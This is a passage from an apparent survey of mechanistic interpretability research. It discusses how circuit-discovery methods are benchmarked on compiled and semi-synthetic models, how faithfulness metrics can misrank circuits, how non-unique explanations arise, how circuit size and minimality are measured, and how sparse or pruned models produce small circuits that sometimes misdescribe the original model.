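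Their main example is the program that gives the proportion of characters so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, the compiled model works as follows:

1. An MLP block writes 1 wherever the character is "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, an attention head averages these values over that position and all earlier ones, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The model also has a second attention layer and a second MLP layer that do nothing. The right circuit is therefore one head and one MLP block. If a discovery method uses the same kind of ablation as the reference circuit and returns anything else, it has made a mistake.

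Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model still worked when they reduced its 14 dimensions to six. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, but the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number, so even a little training had made the known circuit slightly wrong.

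Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted realistic weights without losing the known circuit. They trained small transformers from scratch, and used the training itself to force a chosen circuit into each one:

1. Assign each node of the chosen circuit to a head or MLP block in the new network.
2. Run the compiled model and the new network on the same input, but give one node, in both, the value it takes on a different input. Penalise the new network if the two outputs differ.
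3. Do the same to a component of the new network that has no counterpart in the circuit. Penalise the network if its answer changes.
4. Train the network to give correct answers in ordinary runs as well.

The paper added the third step to an existing method. Networks trained without this step passed the swaps in step 2, but components outside the circuit still affected their answers.

InterpBench contains 86 of these semi-synthetic models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until each passed every swap on the validation data. Under mean ablation, only nodes in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation, some nodes outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Step 3 may explain the result,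 because it lets a component outside the circuit add the same constant on every input. Only zero ablation would remove that constant, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr experiment.

### Grading discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues grade a method by the edges it finds, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). If a method ranks all the edges by importance, its AUROC is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. Unlike a faithfulness score, AUROC doesn't reward a circuit for producing the right output through the wrong edges.

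ACDC and EAP-IG did best on the 16 main models, but the data didn't show which of the two was better. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over nodes. Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but they had relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand.

Plain EAP did poorly, although Syed and colleagues had found that it matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because the networks had been trained until they passed every swap. EAP multiplies by a gradient, so it may have failed because of how these models were made. It's hard to tell from this test how EAP would do on an ordinary language model.

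Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover circuits in their small models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious. They treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", but add that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. Such a method could fail on compiled models and still work on real ones. EAP's trouble with small gradients may be an example.

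The models also leave out much of what makes real circuits difficult. Each one performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. RASP programs produce definite answers and use all-or-nothing attention, but heads in GPT-2 make answers somewhat more or less likely. The simplified IOI circuit has only Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. It lacks the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely, and these caused many of the problems with the original circuit.

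### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A discovery method can return the better of two circuits only if its score ranks that circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores rank the better circuit higher. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary trained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and a task in which GPT-2 small completes an acronym. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that a circuit could not score higher by keeping more of the model.

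Each circuit gets two scores:

- Validation faithfulness, F, is minus the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts. Higher is better.
- Held-out agreement, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. (For Greater-Than, Q counts valid answers instead.) Geng and colleagues always measure Q with resample ablation, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt.

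Of two circuits, the better one, B, is the one with the higher Q. Faithfulness misranks the pair if the worse circuit, W, has the higher F:

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B).

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits by hand to rule out errors from a discovery algorithm. They replaced between one component and 75% of a reference circuit with an equal number of components from outside it. When they compared the edited circuits with one another under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four trained-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

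Misranking was often much more common when they calculated F with zero ablation. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about what random choice would give. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On one InterpBench task, 71.7% of the edited circuits scored higher than the known circuit even though their Q was lower by an average of 61 points. But when Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the published one, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

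They then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method returned. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on the four trained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss of Q in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | F under resample ablation | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
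| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Other metrics did no better. Across all four methods under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers 17.6%. Agreement among the three metrics isn't a safe guide either, since all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

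Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing every signal outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs that they would not get in a normal run. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replaced signals, even if another circuit better reproduces the model's normal behaviour.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on the held-out prompts and differed in Q by at least half a point. For each pair, they left the circuits unchanged, chose some of the connections outside them, and restored the signals that these connections carry in the intact model. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups into which they had sorted the connections, typically 17 connections leading into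 a single component.

### How much the misrankings prove

Many of the misranked pairs are nearly ties. For IOI, Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so one answer is worth a third of a point. The median loss under resample ablation among the discovered circuits for the trained models was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when they counted these pairs, and they measured F and Q on different prompts. If two circuits were equally good, chance differences between the two sets of prompts would often put one ahead on F and the other on Q. Without an estimate of how often this happens, we can't tell how much of the 13% to 24% is due to a fault in the score.

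Noise can't explain the largest losses. Among the edited circuits for the trained models, zero ablation misranked 16,234 pairs, and in 10,607 of them the two circuits differed by at least five points. But Q always uses resample ablation, so these pairs show a disagreement between two kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues had already argued test different things. The result is still a useful warning against picking a circuit with one type of ablation and then relying on it under another.

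F and Q also measure different things, even with the same ablation. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is about 0.0008 for the first circuit and 0.49 for the second, so the first scores much better on F. The second scores better on Q because its top answer is still "Mary". Most people would probably say the first circuit describes the model better and Q ranks the two wrongly.

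Q tracks damage to known circuits. The ten InterpBench reference circuits have a Q of 97% to 100%, and replacing more of a circuit's edges generally lowers it. For IOI, average Q fell from 99% with one edge replaced to 48% with 75% of edges replaced. But Q doesn't reliably identify the right circuit. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG returned 25 to 30 different circuits with an average Q of 100%, and on six of those seven the known circuit scored slightly lower. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, so their results show a failure to rank circuits by behaviour.

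The restoration experiment's result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, ten at each of five sizes, and counted a pair as repaired if any set worked. If each attempt had a 5% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The largest sets restored 80% of the groups, which brings both circuits close to the full model and may leave only small differences between their scores. Testing on held-out prompts rules out repairs that only fit the validation prompts, but it doesn't show that restoration favours the better circuit in particular.

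Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to repeat the search on pairs that F had ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, it would only be changing the order of pairs with close scores. The experiment shows that the ranking of the misranked pairs it tested depends on signals from outside the circuits, sometimes on very few of them, but not how often context distortion causes misranking in general.

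### Many explanations of one network

If dozens of circuits match a model's answers perfectly, as in the EAP-IG results, there may be no single right circuit to find, though some of those circuits may differ only in edges that do nothing. To run the InterpBench circuits edge by edge, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, which in one case turned 30 listed edges into 587.

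In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether the explanation of a network is identifiable under the criteria that interpretability researchers use. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation and tested two strategies for explaining them.

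In the "where-then-what" approach, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts mean. Wang and colleagues studied IOI in roughly this way. In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers first propose an algorithm, then search the network for activations that play the role of each variable, as in the search for a carry signal in Llama 3.1.

For one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or roughly 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. The other strategy, mapping algorithms onto the network, produced 159 mappings that passed the test perfectly. More than one algorithm passed, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place. The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network.

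The test for what-then-where is demanding, which makes this result more surprising. Take two ways to compute XOR from inputs A and B:

- Compute "either" (A or B) and "both" (A and B), then output 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false.
- Compute "only A" and "only B", then output 1 if one of them is true.

Suppose we don't know whether a neuron represents "both" or "only A". We can test this by running the network on A = 1, B = 1 while giving the neuron the value it has when A = 0, B = 1. If the neuron represents "both", then "both" becomes false while "either" remains true, so the output should be 1. If it represents "only A", then the two variables in the second algorithm are false, so the output should be 0. A complete set of such swaps can therefore rule out one of these roles for a given neuron, but different parts of the same network could still pass the tests as variables of different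 algorithms.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which may leave much more room for rival explanations than a language task would. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for rival explanations in pretrained language models from three families. For each natural-language question, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report as the explanation. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So the problem also occurs outside toy networks, but it may be milder where a model has a clear answer. Researchers disagree about whether the alternatives in language models are harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes different circuits in Pythia models as functionally interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were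 not.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or change what the model does. This is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree about the cases that matter. An engineer who only wants to know the network's output for A = 1, B = 0 can use any of the 85 circuits. But circuits that reproduce the original behaviour perfectly may still disagree about the effect of a new intervention. If disabling one circuit leaves another that can do the same job, as in Niels and Iván's backup example, the explanation has failed by the practical standard too.

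The other reply is that the criteria are too weak, and that stricter ones might leave only one explanation. This would suit someone who wants to know what the network is actually computing, but the remaining explanation could still be wrong. For example, choosing the smallest circuit would eliminate most of the 85, but a trained network doesn't necessarily use the smallest circuit possible.

### When two explanations count as the same

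Before counting rival explanations, we have to decide which of them differ. Two circuits might carry out the same algorithm in different places, or two descriptions might express the same idea in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations, where an explanation's implementations are the networks whose workings it correctly describes.

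By this definition, the two XOR algorithms would be equivalent only if every network that fits one also fits the other, so one network that fits both is not enough. When the two sets of implementations don't match exactly, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between them. They take the distance from each implementation of either explanation to the nearest implementation of the other, and the largest of these distances is d_interp.

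Nobody can list every implementation, so they prove that one can estimate d_interp from the networks' internal activations. Let d_repr be the error left over when one tries to convert each network's activations into the other's with a linear map. Leaving out some terms for approximation error, the two bounds are

d_repr / (L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr.

L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly, and κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each explanation differ from one another. Short, abstract explanations are the easiest for people to understand, but they fit many dissimilar networks, so their κ is large and the upper bound gives its weakest guarantee.

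Their practical test, called Congruity, compares two models without requiring a description of either one's algorithm:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
3. Repeat n times, which gives 2n comparisons, and let s be the number in which the model's own variant was at least as close.
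4. Calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time, so with n = 10, s is about 10 and the score is about 1. If the model's own variant is always closer, s is 20 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, using a technique from Gupta and colleagues. Models with the same program had high Congruity. Models with different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting models, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

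They then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, because earlier studies had found that each family uses a consistent circuit but the two circuits differ. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with which it has high Congruity, such as Pythia-2.8B. Some pairs across the two families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

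A middling score is harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva found a Congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's next-word prediction and a task in which it labels parts of speech. That is higher than the average for two different sorting programs, although next-word prediction involves much more than grammar. The scores seem more useful for comparing pairs of models on one task than as an absolute scale.

Congruity also depends on the circuits it starts from. For IOI, Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering components that earlier studies left out of the circuits. If one of those components matters, as Wang and colleagues' completeness tests suggest for GPT-2 small, altering it could change the algorithm that the variant was supposed to share.

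## Circuit size and edge count

A circuit that contains the whole model gets a perfect faithfulness score but explains nothing, so researchers also want circuits to be small. A small circuit takes less work to interpret because it has fewer parts. It is also a stronger claim, because it implies that nearly all of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour. But node and edge counts mean little without a definition of a node.

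### What a count measures

An MLP block in GPT-2 small is one node if nodes are whole blocks. If nodes are neurons, it is 768 nodes when "neurons" means the numbers the block outputs, or 3,072 when it means the hidden units inside the block. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, offers both options. So a circuit of 50 nodes could be about a third of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks, or about 0.1% of its hidden neurons.

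Building a circuit from different units can make it smaller without improving the explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with circuits made of features, units that a second network learns to extract from the model's activations. The average circuit had 2,242 neurons or 226 features. The two kinds of circuit were about equally necessary for their tasks and equally specific to them. Each feature combines many of the model's own activations, so the number of features leaves out some of the circuit's complexity.

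Percentages can also mislead when comparing circuits in models of different sizes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits took up 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70m but 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b. The larger model has far more edges, so a smaller percentage doesn't necessarily mean its circuits have fewer edges.

Circuits listed as nodes are also hard to compare with circuits listed as edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) converts nodes to edges by assuming that all the remaining nodes are fully connected. To convert edges to nodes, it counts a node as removed only if no edge enters or leaves it. Both conventions tend to make the converted circuit look large.

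Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count for their benchmark, MIB:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|,

summed over every edge in the circuit. N_u is the set of numbers that the sending component u outputs, and N_C is the set of those numbers that the circuit keeps. Suppose a head outputs 768 numbers and has 100 outgoing edges. Keeping the whole head costs 100 edges, and keeping 192 of its numbers costs 25. If the circuit names only three of the head's edges, the cost is 3. By this count, a method that selects whole nodes can hardly ever match the size of one that selects edges. Some researchers avoid counting parts altogether, and measure simplicity by the length of a proof about the model.

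### Four grades of minimality

Even when everyone counts the same thing, "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network outputs the XOR (⊕) of all six nodes. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. In this example, a circuit is faithful only if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

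| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks it | All six nodes (v₁ is essential, but v₆ isn't) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

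The locally minimal circuit can still shrink:

1. With all three nodes, the output is x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂, which is correct.
2. Without v₁, the output is x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0, which is wrong whenever x₂ is 1.
3. Without v₂ or without v₃, the output is x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1.
4. Without both v₂ and v₃, the output is x₂, which is correct again.

Each of the three nodes looks essential when tested alone, although two of them only cancel each other, like the constants −1 and +1 in Niels and Iván's toy model. The circuit {v₂, v₄} outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Nothing can be removed from it, but it is still twice the size of {v₁}. Wang and colleagues' criterion for the IOI circuit is weaker than local minimality, because the researcher may ablate other heads first.

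This matters because many discovery methods, including ACDC, remove components one at a time. Suppose such a method starts with all six nodes and works backward from v₆. It removes v₆, then finds that removing any other single node breaks the circuit. It stops at five nodes even though one would be enough, and a second pass wouldn't remove any more.

Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass does reach a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test isn't monotonic in the toy network, where {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} isn't. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic either, because adding a head that makes the right answer less likely can lower the score. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonic tests by certifying circuits over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values.

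Stronger guarantees of minimality take more tests. For a model with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests, while repeated passes may need about n² tests to guarantee local minimality. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the binary search takes roughly 15 tests, and the repeated passes may need about a billion. Checking every possible circuit to find the smallest would take 2ⁿ tests.

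Hadad and colleagues also found a way to compute a lower bound on the size of faithful circuits without checking every circuit. They look for small groups of components that break the model when removed. Under a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, so no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. On small image classifiers, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this bound, so no smaller faithful circuit existed.

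### Scoring a range of sizes

A circuit is only ever minimal for a given standard of faithfulness. If a researcher demands a score of 95% instead of 85%, the smallest circuit that passes may be much larger. MIB avoids choosing a standard by asking each discovery method for ten circuits, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. Plotting the faithfulness score f against the fraction of edges k gives a curve, which Mueller and colleagues summarise with two areas:

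- Integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk. Higher is better.
- Integrated circuit–model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk. Zero is best.

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. One approximates each by averaging the heights at each pair of neighbouring sizes, multiplying by the distance between the sizes, and adding the results. In an invented example with fewer points, the scores are 0 with no edges, 0.6 with 10% of them, 1.2 with 20%, 1.1 with 50%, and 1 for the full model.

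| Range of k | f at each end | Contribution to CPR | Contribution to CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.030 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.070 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.030 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 1.15 × 0.3 = 0.345 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.99 | 0.17 |

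The CPR would be 1 if every circuit matched the model exactly. This method gets 0.99 because its larger circuits overshoot by about as much as its smaller ones fall short. CMD counts both as errors, so they don't cancel out.

The next table gives some of MIB's results, all with resample ablation. The first three numeric columns show CMD, and the last shows AUROC on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. "Science questions" come from the harder set of a school-level multiple-choice test.

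| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Science questions, Llama 3.1 (8B) | AUROC, known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on whole nodes | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG is the best method on average but doesn't lead in every column. Whole-node circuits did poorly, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the number of edges that each node adds. Circuits found with resample ablation beat those found with mean ablation, but the benchmark also tests with resample ablation, which favours them. Exact patching had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small but, on a different model, did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. These results don't contradict each other,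 but they show that doing well on one measure doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

The areas also give little weight to circuits small enough for people to study. Half of each area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only a twentieth comes from circuits with less than 5% (about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small). A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges (about 650) and everything with 5% would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as EAP and EAP-IG score on IOI. CMD is a fair way to compare methods, but a low value doesn't mean that a method finds small circuits.

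MIB's procedure was still in use in August 2026, when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adopted its ten circuit sizes and both area metrics, CPR and CMD, though that paper's primary metric is AUROC. Unlike AUROC, CPR and CMD don't require a known circuit, so they work on ordinary models.

### Training a model to have small circuits

One can train a model that has small circuits instead of searching harder for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (single entries in the residual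 stream's list of numbers).

Their nodes are very small. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. So a neuron that reads one residual stream channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To measure circuit size, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task:

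1. Give every node an on/off switch, and fix any node that is off at its average activation over the training data.
2. Train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
3. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count its edges.

The average circuit size is the geometric mean of the 20 edge counts, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

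The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark.

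The edge count leaves out connections that the task doesn't use. This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two core neurons and two core attention channels to the rest of the network. A circuit for counting nested brackets looks even simpler, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It correctly predicted some inputs that fool the full model. Leo Gao and colleagues had also removed 59 other units, with another 1,217 edges, from the description and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They thought it would be difficult to trace this circuit without data from the task.

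The 16-fold figure also calls for caution because it counts edges. In a dense model, nearly all connections between nodes have nonzero weights, so a dense circuit would have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. Leo Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check whether people could understand the circuits, a researcher spent about a day on each of three. Training a sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability.

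### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In February 2026, Jacob Drori replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI with "him" and "her", and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. He counted nodes, so having fewer edges per node couldn't by itself produce a smaller count. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested they weren't what the models were using.

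The first test used a nonsense task. Drori pruned a model to complete sentences such as "when Rita went out," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The full model doesn't do this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few for a made-up task. With thousands of nodes to switch off, a search can build a new behaviour out of the model's parts.

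Drori then compared what the same parts did before and after pruning. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels (which carry the information that a head copies) were almost inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning. A third circuit used a node to detect questions, though that node's activation in the full model didn't distinguish questions from other sentences.

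Some circuits also followed a different rule from the model's. In the simplified IOI task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and must complete it with the pronoun for the first person named. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve all of these by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun, but this fails if both people have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

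Drori concluded that the pruning method was at fault and that his results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. He chose zero ablation, an important departure from the original method, because it gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. We don't know how often the OpenAI circuits have the same faults, but researchers who aim for small circuits would naturally choose the ablation that gives the smallest ones.

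### Stricter tests give larger circuits

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component uses it, can make a pruned circuit look better than it is. Ablating most of the model shrinks the stream, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left. If the stream shrinks to a quarter of its usual size, a weak signal for the right answer becomes four times as strong. Drori prevented this by freezing the scaling factors at their values in the full model, and the circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On IOI sentences with matching genders, freezing helped the circuits from his larger model but hurt those from his smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

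Another repair is to vary which parts outside the circuit are ablated. If these parts are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are on or off. One can ablate random subsets of them, or search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used both kinds of test on a language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, which serve as the nodes of a circuit.

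For the prompt "The princess lost", the model should continue with "her". The size of the circuit depended on how they ablated the other pieces while pruning:

| Ablation during pruning | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" under adversarial ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All other pieces fully ablated | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random ablation | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | Not reported |

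The six pieces gave "her" a high probability when all the other pieces were off, and even worked for "The lady lost". But the prediction collapsed when an adversary could choose which of the others to leave partly or fully on. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that promote different words. A model running normally has to do both. The six-piece circuit may still be useful for tracing where information about gender travels.

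Ordinary ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain pieces of the second attention layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same pieces from a circuit and fully ablated everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. When they used adversarial ablation instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

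In adversarial ablation, an adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in a particular input. One remedy is to make the adversary choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. Adversarial pruning doesn't guarantee a complete circuit. For "The prince lost", pruning kept 160 pieces, but under adversarial ablation they gave "his" a probability of 0.383, compared with 0.512 in the full model.

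A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that these results cast doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. A few prompts in one small model can't establish this for the whole field, but Drori found similar failures in a different kind of model. The drawback of the stricter test is the size of the circuit, which has 150 pieces for one word of one sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all of it.

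### Fewer weights, but no fewer nodes

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, so deleting most of an ordinary model's weights would be a convenient alternative if it produced simpler circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tests this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to that class.

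Zhang designed the search to avoid some of the problems Drori found. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so correcting the model's mistakes did not improve their results. Zhang also limited normalisation so that it could not amplify the remaining signals more than it would in the full model. Because a less faithful circuit can be smaller, Zhang trimmed each class's circuits until they agreed with their models equally well.

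| Measure | Dense model | 70% of weights deleted | 90% of weights deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit size, share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity score measures how cleanly the weights divide into separate clusters, compared with randomly shuffled weights. By this measure, the pruned models looked much simpler. Their circuits also had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's, at about 11,000 each (15% of 74,160).

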